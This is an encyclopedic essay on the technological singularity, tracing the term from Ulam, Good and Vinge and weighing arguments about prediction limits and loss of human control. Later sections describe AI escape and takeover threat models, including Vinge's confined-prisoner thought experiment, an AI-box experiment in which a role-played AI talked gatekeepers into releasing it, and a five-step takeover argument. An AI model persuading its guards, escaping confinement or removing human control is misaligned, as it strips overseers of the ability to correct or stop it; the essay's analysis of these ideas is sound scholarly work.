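# The technological singularity: unpredictable change or AI takeover?

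## Where the word came from and the questions it runs together

The technological singularity is a hypothetical turning point in history caused by technology. In most versions, it comes when artificial intelligence (AI) begins to outthink the people who built it. The term first appeared in print in the early 1980s, in a science-fiction writer's magazine column. Philosophers, economists and computer scientists have since adopted it but disagree about what it means. Some mean a point past which nobody can foresee how society will change. Others mean an event in which AI takes control of the world, perhaps abruptly. Eden, Steinhart and colleagues (2012), in *Singularity Hypotheses*, define it loosely enough to cover both, as "an event or phase" that radically changes human civilization.

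That looseness causes trouble. In July 2026 Sam Altman, the head of the AI company OpenAI, said that the world was now in the singularity, which he described as part of one exponential curve with no decisive tipping point. Anyone who takes the word to mean machines seizing power would have understood him to mean something very different. In *Past developments and present capabilities*, the opening chapter of the book *Superintelligence*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom declines to write about the "miscellaneous notions" that people gather under the word.

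### The borrowed metaphor

In mathematics, a singularity is a point where a formula gives no usable value. For example, 1/x is 10 at x = 0.1 and 1,000 at x = 0.001, but it has no value at x = 0 because division by zero has no answer. The formula stops applying at zero, although zero itself is an ordinary number.

Physicists use "singularity" for what lies at the centre of a black hole. Darling's *singularity* describes it as a region, predicted by general relativity (Einstein's theory of gravity), where spacetime curves infinitely and the known laws of physics no longer apply. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Singularities and Black Holes* (2009) describes it more carefully as a breakdown in the geometry of spacetime or in some other basic physical structure. A boundary called the event horizon surrounds the singularity. Nothing that crosses it inward can come back out, not even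 light, so an outside observer cannot see what is inside. The infinity may well be a flaw in general relativity, and Darling notes that a proper quantum theory of gravity might remove it.

So the metaphor combines the ideas of a model that breaks down, a quantity that goes to infinity, and a boundary that nobody can see past. Writers on technology have used some of these ideas more than others.

### From von Neumann to Vinge

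The fear of machines taking over is older than the word "singularity". In 1951 the computing pioneer Alan Turing argued, without mentioning a singularity, that thinking machines would soon outstrip human powers and that people should therefore at some stage "expect the machines to take control". Muehlhauser (2012), in *AI Risk & Opportunity*, places this passage near the start of a timeline of such arguments.

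The earliest known use of "singularity" for technological progress is in *John von Neumann 1903-1957*, an obituary by the mathematician Stanislaw Ulam (1958). Von Neumann, one of the founders of modern computing, had been Ulam's friend for 25 years. Ulam recalled a conversation between them about the ever faster progress of technology and changes in the way people live. He wrote that these seemed to be leading toward "some essential singularity in the history of the race", after which human life could not go on in its familiar form.

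A good deal of later writing rests on that one sentence. Ulam gives no date for the conversation and does not present the sentence as a quotation, so the phrasing may be Ulam's own. The letters between Oppenheimer and Ulam (1958) include a first draft of the obituary that already contains the sentence. Ulam sent this draft to the physicist Robert Oppenheimer in December 1957, warning that it was "written in haste". In both versions, the sentence follows von Neumann's worry that humanity might one day lose interest in science, which has little to do with machines. "Essential singularity" is also a mathematical term for a point near which a function settles toward no value, not even infinity. Both men knew the term, but nothing in the obituary shows whether they meant it strictly. The sentence describes accelerating technology and an end to life as people know it, with no mention of superhuman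 minds or of who would be in charge afterwards.

The idea of superhuman minds came from I. J. Good, a British statistician. In a lecture at an IBM laboratory in December 1958, which IBM printed the next year as *Speculations on Perceptrons and Other Automata* (Good, 1959), he imagined a machine, costing perhaps $100 million, that was good enough to design a better one. Then, he said, "an 'explosion' will clearly occur". He expected people to hand all the problems of science and technology to machines and no longer need to work. He thought the result might be a Utopia or the extermination of the human race, depending on how the machines handled matters, and that the important thing would be to give them the aim of serving human beings. He also thought that no artificial brain would be much use until it neared a critical size, so the world might pass very quickly from having no very good machine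 to having a great many. He therefore favoured work on simulating intelligence on ordinary computers, since it would lengthen the transition and give people a chance to adapt.

Good gave the argument its standard form in 1965, in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*. Good defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that can "far surpass all the intellectual activities of any man however clever." Because designing machines is one of those activities, such a machine could design better machines, which could design better ones still. Good argued that an "intelligence explosion" would follow, a feedback loop in which AI improves AI and each gain speeds the next. The first ultraintelligent machine would be "the last invention that man need ever make", provided that it was "docile enough to tell us how to keep it under control."

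Vinge (1993), in *Technological Singularity*, quotes that proviso, but the Oxford researcher Anders Sandberg (2009), in *An overview of models of technological singularity*, ends the quotation just before it. The shortened passage concerns only how fast machines improve and leaves out Good's point that the happy outcome depends on control.

Vernor Vinge, a mathematician and science-fiction writer, connected the word with superhuman minds. The Historical Dictionary of Science Fiction's *Singularity* entry reprints an interview in which Vinge recalled first saying "technological singularity" on a panel in 1982. In *Miscellaneous nonfiction, and a bibliography*, Vinge calls a short column in the January 1983 issue of the magazine *Omni* "my first in-print fling at the Singularity." The column predicted that people would soon create intelligences greater than their own. History would then reach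 a transition that nobody could see into, which Vinge compared to "the knotted space-time at the center of a black hole", and people would no longer understand the world after it. Vinge complained, partly as a writer, that realistic stories about an interstellar future had become impossible to write. An author who wanted to set a story more than a century ahead needed a nuclear war in between to keep the world intelligible.

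Vinge's 1993 essay, which he presented at a symposium co-sponsored by NASA, brought the idea to a much wider audience. It lists four routes to greater-than-human intelligence: computers that "wake up", networks that do so together with their users, interfaces so close that the user counts as superhuman, and biological improvement of the human brain. AI is only one of these. Vinge also quotes Ulam's sentence, but he thinks von Neumann had normal progress in mind, whereas for Vinge "the superhumanity is the essence of the Singularity." Without superhuman minds, he argues, the world would get a glut of new technology that it never properly absorbed.

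Yet the same essay runs several ideas together. Vinge calls the coming change "a throwing-away of all the human rules" that may happen "in the blink of an eye", and describes it as a runaway "beyond any hope of control." These claims are separate, since the old rules could stop working over fifty years, and a change that takes a week could leave people in control.

Vinge separated these questions in 1998, when he answered comments from thirteen critics and sympathisers that the economist Robin Hanson had collected in *A Critical Discussion of Vinge's Singularity Concept*. He reduced the idea to two points, that superhuman intelligence is a plausible result of a few more years of technical progress, and that progress after it would be "qualitatively less understandable" than progress before. Extreme speed became a "plausible side effect". The destruction of humanity was another side effect,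 which the definition unfortunately did not rule out. Nothing had to become infinite, and Vinge agreed that the hint of infinity was probably the word's greatest weakness. He had wanted to borrow from physics and mathematics the idea of a place where a smooth, simple model fails and people need a more complicated description. In *Singularity*, a message from the same debate, he added that the two points did not specify the form of the world afterwards at all.

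Other people have used the word without Vinge's point about understanding, as quotations in the Historical Dictionary of Science Fiction show. In Marc Stiegler's 1989 short story *The Gentle Seduction*, a character describes a time when technology changes too fast for people to keep up. A character in a 1996 novel by Ken MacLeod vows that humans will come to control the Singularity as they learned to control fire. A 2011 article in *The New Yorker* uses the word for the moment when AI matches human intelligence.

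### Three schools of thought

Eliezer Yudkowsky (2007), a writer who has done much to shape the debate about AI's dangers, sorted the uses of "singularity" into three schools. Each school has a fairly modest core claim and a bolder strong claim.

| School | Core claim | Strong claim | Advocates |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accelerating change | Technology feeds on itself, so change speeds up. The recent past is a poor guide to how much change to expect. | Technology follows smooth curves, typically exponential ones. People can therefore predict with fair precision when new technologies, AI among them, will arrive. | Ray Kurzweil, John Smart |
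| Event horizon | Human brains have produced all progress so far. Once technology improves on human intelligence, the future will differ in kind. | Only a mind at least as smart can know what a superhuman mind would do. The future after such minds appear is absolutely unpredictable. | Vernor Vinge |
| Intelligence explosion | Intelligence produces technology. If technology can produce greater intelligence, the loop closes and feeds itself. | Each improvement triggers, on average, more than one further improvement of similar size. Intelligence surges far past the human level before it meets physical limits. | I. J. Good, Eliezer Yudkowsky |

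The phrase "more than one" in the last row is the basis of the comparison with a nuclear chain reaction. If each improvement triggers more than one further improvement on average, the series grows until something stops it, and if each triggers fewer than one, the series dies out.

Yudkowsky's main observation is that the three core claims support one another, while the strong claims tend to conflict. If technology is accelerating, minds better than human ones should arrive sooner. If they do arrive, they can speed up technology further by working on it, and a world they help to shape should look stranger than one humans shape alone.

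A forecaster might extend a smooth curve of computing power to 2099 and use it to predict what the world will be like. If superhuman minds arrive before then, the forecast contradicts the event-horizon view, because it requires guessing what those minds will do. It also contradicts the strong form of the intelligence explosion, because minds running at transistor speed would push progress well above the old curve. Yudkowsky describes these two conflicts but leaves the reader to infer the third. A theorist who says that intelligence will surge until it meets physical limits is predicting what happens in a period that the event-horizon school calls unpredictable.

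The words "tend to" leave room for exceptions, because trend lines and the event horizon conflict only when a forecaster extends the curve past the arrival of superhuman minds. Vinge combines the two in his 1993 essay. He uses the steady growth of computer hardware to estimate when greater-than-human intelligence will appear, then says the world after that is unknowable. Kurzweil, an inventor whose books made the singularity popular, relies on the curve for more than this. He dates the singularity itself to 2045, according to the summary of the schools on the Alignment Forum, a website for AI safety research.

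Sandberg's longer taxonomy lists nine meanings. Four match or resemble Yudkowsky's schools: accelerating change, the prediction horizon, the intelligence explosion, and the emergence of superintelligence. The others are self-improving technology; a phase transition to new forms of organisation; a disaster caused by growing complexity; the inflexion point at which growth stops speeding up and starts to slow; and infinite progress in finite time, which Sandberg says few people, if any, find plausible. Yudkowsky had already dismissed the inflexion point as a definition with no argument behind it. Sandberg adds that any of these singularities might be local, with one entity or small group pulling ahead, or global, with the whole economy changing. Each might also unfold on any timescale from that of computers to that of history. Sandberg notes that Vinge's essay uses several of the meanings at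 once.

Neither scheme has an entry for machines taking control. The closest is Sandberg's phase transition, one version of which has artificial intelligences succeeding humanity. Sandberg also describes a model called "linear takeover", but "takeover" there means that machine intelligence, rising steadily from a very low start, overtakes human intelligence, which stays constant. The model has no term for power. The crossing may look sudden even though the machines never sped up, because people barely notice differences among machines far below their own level. *The Singularity Overview and Framework*, a 2012 post on the blog *Philosophical Disquisitions*, explicitly separates an "Explosion thesis" from an "Unfriendliness thesis", each of which needs its own defence.

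### Four terms and three questions

A superintelligence is a mind that far exceeds the best humans at nearly all intellectual work. A program that beats every human at chess but can do nothing else is not one. Vinge distinguished "weak superhumanity", a human-like mind that runs much faster, from "strong superhumanity", a mind that also thinks better. He suggested that a dog's mind running at very high speed might not reach a single human insight in a thousand years. Philosophers often build superintelligence into the meaning of the singularity. In *The Singularity*, for example, Chalmers uses both "singularity" and "intelligence explosion" for a rapid rise to superintelligence in which each generation of intelligent systems creates a more intelligent one.

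A takeover is an event in which AI systems gain control of the world against human wishes and humans cannot reverse it. A machine outperforming people or putting them out of work is not a takeover in this sense.

A tool, such as a drill, is a machine that acts only when and as a person uses it. An agent pursues an aim over many steps and chooses its own actions along the way. For example, an AI program acts as an agent when someone tells it to repair a piece of software and lets it decide which files to open and which changes to try. Vinge relied on this distinction in 1993 when he argued that people could no more use Good's ultraintelligent machine as a "tool" than rabbits or chimpanzees can use people.

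With those terms in hand, the single word "singularity" separates into three questions.

*Can people foresee what comes next?* Predictability is a matter of degree. In 1998, Vinge claimed that progress would become less understandable. That is much weaker than claiming that the future becomes absolutely unpredictable, which would need further evidence.

*How fast does it come?* In 1993, Vinge wondered what the world would look like "a month or two (or a day or two)" after the event. In 1998 he still expected a very fast transition, but he thought a slow one was possible and hoped for it because he believed it would be far safer.

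*Who is in control afterwards?* Turing expected it to be the machines. Good left the question open and said the answer depended on the machine's aims and docility. An intelligence explosion could be over in weeks and produce a world nobody had foreseen, yet still leave people in charge if the machine's aims and docility allowed it.

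## The singularity as a limit on prediction

Vinge gave the best-known answer to whether people can foresee what comes after the singularity. He held that they cannot once minds greater than theirs drive events. He put this most bluntly in *Singular Visionary*, an interview for *Wired* (Kelly, 1995), where he said that he used the word "singularity" because "things are completely unknowable beyond that point." This idea can be called the prediction limit, and it is the same as the event-horizon view.

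### Vinge's case

Vinge came to the idea when he was unable to write the obvious sequel to "Bookworm, Run!", his 1966 story about a chimpanzee with artificially raised intelligence. The sequel would have been about the first human to get the same treatment. Vinge never wrote it, and when he tried something similar, the editor John Campbell rejected it in a letter that began "Sorry—you can't write this story. Neither can anyone else." Vinge later said he had extrapolated technology in a straightforward way and found himself falling into an abyss.

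By 1993, Vinge thought that writers of "hard" science fiction, who try to work out in detail what technology may do, increasingly "felt an opaque wall across the future". They had once placed what they couldn't imagine millions of years away, but their most careful extrapolations now led to it in the near future. In an interview with Strange Horizons, a science-fiction magazine, he said that even interplanetary empires now looked likely to belong to a post-human era, which saddened him because neither he nor his readers were post-human.

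A novelist's trouble with a plot is weak evidence about the world, but Vinge also argued from a comparison between animals and humans. Animals can adapt to problems, but often no faster than natural selection, which has to test each solution on living creatures. Humans can test solutions in their heads, using a model of the world, so they solve many problems thousands of times faster than natural selection does. Vinge argued that machines running such tests at much higher speeds would open a period as different from the human past as humans are from the lower animals, and that people would then have to discard their old models.

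The strongest version of this argument is that everything known about how societies change comes from a record in which humans did all the inventing. A forecaster who relies on that record assumes that future inventors will resemble past ones, and the arrival of superhuman minds would make that assumption false. Similarly, an observer two million years ago could not have used the behaviour of other primates to foresee law, money or printing.

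Vinge held this view for decades. In a 2008 interview published in *Remembering Vernor Vinge* (Orban, 2024), he placed himself "more strongly on the side of the event horizon" than most people. As an illustration, he said that a goldfish could not understand what he and his interviewer were doing that afternoon.

### A faster mind and a different mind

How well the animal comparison applies depends on what "superhuman" means. Vinge's weak superhumanity differs from a human mind only in speed. If such a mind ran a million times faster, it would do about 19,000 years of thinking in a week. Vinge guessed that it would burn out within a few weeks of outside time. He did not explain why, but elsewhere in the essay he says that a mind of fixed capacity would come to resemble "a repeating tape loop" after a few thousand years.

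A fast human-like mind would be very hard to keep up with, but it would still have human motives and make human kinds of error. People given enough time could retrace its reasoning, and a large team could do some of the work in parallel. The philosopher Max More made this last point in 1998, adding that a very fast thinker would still have to run experiments and wait for the results. Forecasters would therefore fall behind a weakly superhuman mind, perhaps by centuries, but they could in principle understand everything it did.

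Prediction has a hard limit only if there are thoughts that humans could not follow even with unlimited time. Vinge's speeded-up dog faces this kind of limit, because running a dog's mind faster does not give it human abilities. Strong superhumanity is a mind that exceeds human minds in the way human minds exceed a dog's. If such minds are possible, another century to think would not help human forecasters follow their thoughts.

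Although Vinge found it hard to say what a strongly superhuman mind would be like, he imagined minds that could communicate far faster than speech or writing allows, copy and merge parts of themselves, and expand or shrink their self-awareness to fit the task. He thought the usual ideas of good and evil would not suit such minds well, because those ideas assume separate, stable minds with limited communication between them. He also wrote that the best guesses about the world after the singularity would come from thinking about strong superhumanity, which would be odd advice if the singularity truly made prediction impossible.

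### The chess argument

The animal comparison suggests that a lesser mind cannot predict a greater one, but it does not explain why. The usual explanation uses chess. Yudkowsky gives it as the basis of the event-horizon school's strong claim, using the example of Deep Blue, the IBM computer that beat the world champion Garry Kasparov in 1997. The argument has the following steps.

1. Anyone who could always predict Deep Blue's next move could play that move, and would therefore play chess as well as Deep Blue.
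2. A weaker player does not play as well as Deep Blue.
3. So a weaker player cannot always predict Deep Blue's moves.
4. A superhuman intelligence would stand to people, in the world at large, as Deep Blue stands to the weaker player in chess.
5. So people could not always predict what a superhuman intelligence would do.
6. So the future after such an intelligence appears is absolutely unpredictable.

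The first three steps are sound if the game is rich enough. In noughts and crosses, an ordinary adult already knows the best play, so a superhuman player would not surprise them. The word "always" is also necessary, since even a beginner can foresee an obvious recapture. The fourth step assumes that superhuman skill can extend to the whole world as it does to a chessboard. The main problem is the last step, which moves from what the intelligence does to what happens. This works only if a person who cannot predict a series of actions also cannot predict their outcome.

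Yudkowsky himself gave the best-known reply in *Belief in Intelligence* (2008). He could not predict Kasparov's moves, and his guesses would have been the same for a lesser grandmaster, whom he called Mr. G. Yet he expected Kasparov to beat Mr. G, because he knew Kasparov was trying to win and believed Kasparov was good enough to do it.

Suppose a novice who knows only the rules of chess watches a grandmaster play a casual opponent. White has twenty legal first moves, so the novice might give each a 5% chance. If every turn offered twenty choices, the novice's chance of guessing forty of the grandmaster's moves in a row would be about one in 10<sup>52</sup>. The novice can still be 99% confident that the grandmaster will win, and would rarely be wrong.

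If the grandmaster is replaced by a device that picks moves at random, using the probabilities the novice gave the grandmaster's moves, the novice's forecast for each next move stays the same. The forecast for the game reverses, because a player who moves at random loses to almost anyone. The novice's confidence about the result therefore came from knowing the grandmaster's aim and skill, not from forecasting single moves. That knowledge also changes how the novice should interpret a surprising move. If the grandmaster gives up a rook for no visible reason, the novice should suspect a trap, whereas the random device probably gains nothing by losing the rook.

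*Vinge's Principle*, an entry on the AI alignment website Arbital, calls this condition of being surer of the outcome and less sure of the next move "Vingean uncertainty". The condition can arise without intelligence. One reader of Yudkowsky's essay pointed out that a person who sets a thermostat to 20°C can predict the room's temperature indefinitely without knowing when the heating will switch on.

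This reply holds only under certain conditions, which Yudkowsky's other example illustrates. A visitor to a strange city cannot predict any of the turns a friend will take on the way to the airport, but can predict that they will arrive. That prediction depends on the friend wanting the visitor to catch the flight, driving and planning competently, and knowing the city well enough. A superintelligence is competent by definition, but people may not know its goals. Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, a fellow writer on AI risk, predict that AI companies will struggle to steer those goals, according to Lawfare. If they are right, a forecaster may be confident that a superintelligence will achieve its goals but have little idea what they are.

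Some predictions are still possible even then. A successful chess engine protects its queen, whatever its style of play, because a queen is useful for winning. An observer might likewise expect a capable system to secure whatever is useful for many different aims.

Chess also has features that the world lacks. The novice can predict the winner because the players are unequal. If two grandmasters are equally strong, the novice knows what both want but can't say who will win, and a world with several superhuman minds in conflict might be like that. The rules of chess also limit what a player can do, whereas nobody has a complete list of the actions possible in the world. The novice cannot imagine everything a strong program might do on the board but, as Arbital's *Cognitive uncontainability* notes, knows that it will not reach out and upset the board.

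### How much is unforeseeable

"Unpredictable" can therefore mean at least three things, and the evidence needed for each is very different.

People cannot predict details such as which inventions, designs or strategies a superhuman mind will come up with. The chess argument directly supports this claim.

*Outcomes are unforeseeable.* People cannot predict what sort of world will result, including whether it will have humans in it or who will be rich. This might be true if nobody knew the aims of the minds in charge, or if evenly matched minds had opposed aims. A gap in ability between people and those minds would not be enough by itself.

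The claim that nothing is foreseeable means that no possible future deserves more confidence than any other. The chess argument does not come close to supporting this claim. Ignorance of every machine's aims would not establish it either, because the laws of physics would still rule out some futures.

"Completely unknowable" means that nothing can be foreseen, but in the same answer to Kelly, Vinge also made a major prediction about the outcome when he said that the event would be "the end of the human era".

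### The 1998 discussion

In a published discussion of Vinge's concept in 1998, commenters objected most often to the claim that superhumans would be unknowable. Vinge remarked that in earlier conversations, people had mostly doubted that machines could ever match human minds. Hanson had invited 34 people to comment, and the thirteen who did were mostly science-fiction writers, scientists and futurists. A two-week debate on a mailing list followed.

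Nick Bostrom thought it a mistake to define the singularity as unpredictable. The claim that nobody *can* know anything about the world afterwards is much stronger than the claim that nobody knows much now. If it were true, people would have no reason to try for a good result, because they could not tell which present actions would lead to one. Bostrom proposed that the values of the first superintelligences would largely determine what the world became, because these machines would have the power to reshape it. Since people would build them, they might be able to influence or at least guess those values. Like the chess reply, this argument depends on knowing the machine's goals, and Bostrom allowed that a serious mistake could produce a superintelligence with values nobody intended.

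The physicist Michael Nielsen argued that to predict, in the ordinary sense, is to give some futures better odds than others. Before the American presidential election of 1996, nobody could be certain that Bill Clinton would beat Bob Dole, but nobody sensible gave them equal chances. Ruling futures out also counts as prediction. Relativity, for example, gives strong reason to think that even a dominant AI could not send signals faster than light. Nielsen added that people can go on discovering such limits. In 1982 two groups of researchers noticed that quantum mechanics rules out any device that copies an unknown quantum state, using only facts that physicists had known since the 1920s. Nielsen was less sure that anyone could say much about future politics or economics, which researchers forecast poorly even for the present world.

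Hanson rejected the comparison with goldfish. He argued that goldfish fail to understand people because they seem incapable of any abstract understanding, whereas humans are capable of it. Once a mind has general language and can reason about minds in general, it can understand a good deal about more capable minds, especially if someone explains. Groups of people already understand and manage things too complex for any one member. Hanson therefore thought that our vision of the future "just fades into a fog of possibilities, as usual," rather than ending at a sharp horizon. He also complained that the word "unknowable" had become a mental block that stopped clever people from thinking past a certain point.

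Damien Sullivan, another commentator, made a related argument from computing. A person with enough time and paper can carry out any step-by-step procedure, as a general-purpose computer can. The gap between humans and superhumans might then be like the gap between a computer with little memory and one with a lot, whereas the gap between dogs and humans is more like that between a wristwatch and a computer. If so, strong superhumanity in Vinge's sense does not exist. Sullivan's argument still allows for ideas too big for any human to hold in mind at once, so much of the limit on prediction would remain in practice even though it would not exist in principle.

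On the mailing list, computer scientist Hal Finney accepted the comparison with insects but drew the opposite lesson from it. A butterfly does not understand people, but it has a working model of the world in which large moving animals are dangerous, and with that model it deals with people quite well. Humans might likewise get a few simple things right about superhuman minds while missing nearly everything that goes on in them.

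In his contribution, written ten years before his essay on Kasparov, Yudkowsky defended the limit on prediction more strongly than Vinge did. He wrote that default assumptions about life after the singularity rest on evolution, everyday physics and the game theory of mortals, and that none of these would still apply. He asked whether superhuman agents would have conflicting goals or limited resources, or would even be separate agents. These questions count against Hanson's view and Bostrom's suggestion that economic reasoning could predict the behavior of competing superintelligences, but they count less against Nielsen's appeal to relativity.

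Vinge conceded that he had no "killer argument" against Hanson, only an intuition, and that for some years he had found a more level-headed picture increasingly plausible. In it, the decision-making part of a superhuman might be not much deeper than a human's, but an enormous hidden organisation beneath it would supply extraordinarily good hunches. He still thought the mild claim that progress would become less understandable was "very credible". He also agreed that people should speculate about superhumans, since in a slow transition their lives might depend on it. Hanson replied that Vinge still liked the word "unknowable" for some reason, but had mostly satisfied him that it was not literally true of the world after the singularity.

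### Popper's argument, which needs no superintelligence

One limit on prediction would hold even if nobody ever built a thinking machine. The philosopher Karl Popper set it out in the 1957 preface to *The Poverty of Historicism*, a book against theories, such as Marxism, that claim to predict the stages of history. According to *Can we predict the future course of history?*, a blog post that quotes the preface, Popper argues that the growth of knowledge strongly influences history, and that nobody can predict the future growth of scientific knowledge by rational or scientific methods. He concludes that nobody can predict the future course of history, and that no scientific theory of history can serve as a basis for doing so.

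Popper's argument depends mainly on its middle step, which he defended briefly by saying that "we cannot anticipate today what we shall know only tomorrow." Someone who could state a future discovery in full would already have made it. Popper admitted that this was not a proof. In a later book, published in 1982, he offered a proof that no scientific predictor, "whether a human scientist or a calculating machine", can predict its own future results by scientific methods.

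Unlike Vinge's limit, Popper's applied to forecasters in 1800 as much as it does now. It also applies to the superintelligence itself, which could not predict its own future discoveries any more than Newton could. Superhuman minds might make the limit matter more, because if discoveries come faster and shape more of what happens, Popper's argument covers more of history. On this view, the future becomes gradually harder to predict, as Hanson said, rather than becoming unpredictable at a single point.

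Popper noted that his argument rules out predicting history only to the extent that new knowledge influences it. The argument does not rule out conditional predictions, of the form "if X happens, Y will follow". The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Karl Popper* explains that he considered these the normal work of science. Astronomers can predict eclipses unconditionally only because the solar system is isolated, stable and repetitive, and human society has none of these properties.

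Popper also objected to treating trends as laws. A trend lasts only as long as the conditions behind it, so it cannot support a firm prediction unless someone explains what keeps it going. This objection applies to the forecasters who predict when new technologies will arrive by extending a curve. It also applies to some extent to Vinge, who used the trend in computer hardware to say he would be surprised if the singularity came before 2005 or after 2030.

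Some critics think Popper's argument proves less than he supposed. Mises Wire's *Popper and the Course of History* objects that it is true by definition. If "future knowledge" means what people will know later and do not know now, then nobody knows it now, but this does not show that there will be any. The article compares the argument to a professor's warning that some exam questions will defeat the class because nobody can answer a question whose answer they do not know. The professor has not shown that the exam contains any such questions. The article does grant that big surprises are likely, given how many there were in the past.

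It also mentions a reply others have made to Popper's argument, which is that some people in the early twentieth century predicted television without knowing how to build a set. They foresaw roughly what it would do but not how it would work, much as the chess novice foresees the win but not the moves. Popper's argument, like the chess argument, is therefore strongest about details.

### The black-hole comparison

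In Vinge's image of a black hole, the hidden region behind the event horizon matches the opaque wall. The image also includes a point missing from both arguments, that an astronaut falling into a large black hole would feel nothing special on crossing the horizon. *AI and the doomsday scenario* (2026), an essay on the Substack site Heterodox STEM, treats this as the real genius of the comparison, because people might be unable to tell when someone had created a superintelligence able to improve itself, just as the astronaut learns the truth long after the point of no return. Vinge had similarly suggested in 1993 that the triggering event might surprise even the researchers who caused it. The essay notes that Elon Musk has repeatedly claimed that humanity is already on the event horizon.

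The black hole comparison gives less support to the claim that nothing is foreseeable. Astronomers can work out a black hole's mass from its pull on nearby stars, and the horizon hides the inside only from those who stay outside it. The roboticist Hans Moravec made a similar point to Vinge in 1982. In the interview with Orban, Vinge recalled that Moravec agreed with everything except the word "singularity", because the change would look smooth to anyone taking part. "I intend to ride that curve," Moravec said, and he expected to follow what was going on. Vinge conceded that his claim might be moot if people became smarter along the way. It would still apply to anyone who did not, and to everyone if the change were over before people could enhance themselves.

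The 2026 essay's own objection is that no law of physics compels people to go on building more powerful AI. An astronaut inside a black hole's horizon is past the point of no return, because the laws of physics guarantee the end whatever the astronaut chooses. People, by contrast, could disconnect the internet, cut the power to the supercomputers or physically destroy them, so the essay calls the technological singularity "demonstrably avoidable". To become unstoppable, an AI would at least have to take control of its own sources of power.

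This criticism of the metaphor is right, but it doesn't remove the limit on prediction, since a development can be both stoppable and unforeseeable. Whether a superhuman machine could stop people from switching it off is a separate question about control. The essay's argument also has an internal tension. If nobody can tell when the horizon has been crossed, people won't know when to switch the machines off, and would have to do so early, on suspicion, while the machines still looked useful and harmless.

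Vinge argued in 1993 that work toward superhuman intelligence would continue even if every government understood the threat and was "in deadly fear of it". Each advance in automation gives such an economic and military advantage, he argued, that a ban merely ensures that someone else gets there first. The prediction limit does not apply to this forecast, because it is about human rivalry, which people have long observed, in the years before any superhuman mind exists.

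## The singularity as the loss of human control

Vinge argued that no government can stop the work toward superhuman machines. If he is right, it matters a great deal who would be in charge once they exist. Good left this open in 1965 with his proviso that the first ultraintelligent machine be "docile enough". Vinge thought Good had captured the runaway growth of intelligence but had not pursued "its most disturbing consequences".

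### Vinge on tools, confinement and extinction

Vinge's comparison of humans to rabbits, which could never use people as tools, does not predict a takeover. A machine that people cannot use as a tool need not rule them, and most people give rabbits no thought at all. But rabbits have no influence over whether they encounter a farmer who clears their warren or a walker who leaves it alone.

Eric Drexler, an engineer known for his work on nanotechnology, also expected superhuman machines but thought people could confine them and use their results safely. Vinge answered with a thought experiment about a prisoner locked at home, with only a limited data link to masters who think a million times more slowly. A year of the prisoner's thinking takes about 32 seconds on the masters' clock. Vinge had "little doubt" that the prisoner would find a way out within some years of the prisoner's time, or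 minutes of the masters' time.

The argument requires only that the AI think fast, not that its thoughts be beyond human understanding. It also requires a flaw in the AI's prison, which Vinge does not specify. The guards are an obvious candidate. The Spectator describes an experiment that Yudkowsky ran in 2002, in which a person playing a boxed AI had two hours in an online chat to persuade a human gatekeeper to release it. At least two gatekeepers did, although they knew the "AI" was supposed to be dangerous and it had nothing of value to offer them. This is weak evidence about trained guards because nothing real was at stake, but the "AI" also had only human powers of persuasion.

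*Superintelligence FAQ* (2016), an introduction for lay readers, makes a different case against confinement. A superintelligence sealed in a cave with no internet connection, where only security experts could talk to it, would be useless unless somebody acted on its answers. If the experts asked for a cancer cure and got one, people would mass-produce a chemical the machine had designed and inject it into millions of patients.

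Vinge saw a similar trade-off in building rules into the machine's mind. He thought that rules strict enough to work would make the machine clearly less able than unrestricted versions, and that human competition would favour the more dangerous models. This would not hold if effective rules barely reduced the machine's ability, or if all the competitors accepted them.

Vinge thought the era after a failed confinement could be "pretty bad", with human extinction one possibility. He also cited Drexler's remark that governments with powerful enough technology might decide they no longer needed citizens, a disaster that would leave some humans in command. Vinge thought there might be scarier outcomes than extinction. A posthuman world would still have uses for minds of roughly human ability, perhaps as components of larger minds, and some might be very humanlike but have a one-sided dedication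 that would put a person in a mental hospital. In his more hopeful scenario, humans would become their own successors, and those who chose to stay as they were would be treated kindly, perhaps even given the appearance of being "masters of godlike slaves". Vinge compared the situation to an avalanche that people cannot prevent but can set off in a better or worse way.

The 1993 essay therefore contains both meanings of "singularity", mostly in different passages. The limit on prediction appears in the lines about discarded models and the "opaque wall", and the loss of control in the remark about tools and the discussion of confinement and extinction. The phrase "exponential runaway beyond any hope of control" could fit either meaning, since a process that nobody can steer need not put machines in charge. Vinge himself separates the two ideas in the closing pages, where he imagines the kindest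 outcome he can and still finds that era "essentially strange and different".

### The takeover argument in five steps

Later writers turned Vinge's comparison with animals into an argument that critics can challenge one step at a time. Grace (2022), in *Counterarguments to the basic AI x-risk case*, set out a version of it to list its gaps. ("X-risk" is short for existential risk, the risk of human extinction or something about as bad.) *The Problem*, a 2025 statement by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), presents the argument in its strong form. Yudkowsky, who co-founded MIRI, and Soares, its president, make the same case at length in their 2025 book, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. Combined, Grace's and MIRI's versions run as follows.

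1. AI comes to exceed humans at the skills that yield power, such as science, engineering, strategy and persuasion.
2. It pursues aims of its own.
3. Those aims differ from what people want.
4. Human control would hinder those aims, so the AI has a reason to remove it.
5. The AI has the means to win.

According to AI Frontiers' *Summary of "If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies"* (2025), Yudkowsky and Soares regard loss of control as the one easy prediction about superhuman AI. MIRI grants that predicting exactly what a superintelligence would do seems impossible today, but argues that most of the aims it might have would be very bad for people. Not knowing whether a lottery ticket will win is no reason to put its odds at 50%. Like the novice who bets on the grandmaster, they are confident about the result but not about the moves. So anyone who believes nothing is foreseeable after the singularity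 cannot consistently predict a takeover.

**Skills that yield power.** MIRI sees no reason for AI to stall at the human level. Transistors switch at least ten million times faster than neurons fire, and engineers can add computing power far more easily than evolution could enlarge a brain that has to fit through the birth canal. In the board game Go, AI went within a year from never having won a match against even the weakest professionals to never losing one against the best. Grace replies that some tasks leave little room to improve. Because weather is chaotic, for example, AI probably can't forecast it much further ahead than people do. She expects far more room in contests, where a player only has to be better than the opponent. Much of the struggle for power is a contest, so this objection only weakens the argument a little. Her stronger objection is that the AI's rivals would be people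 with their own AI tools, and the gap between those people and the AI might stay small.

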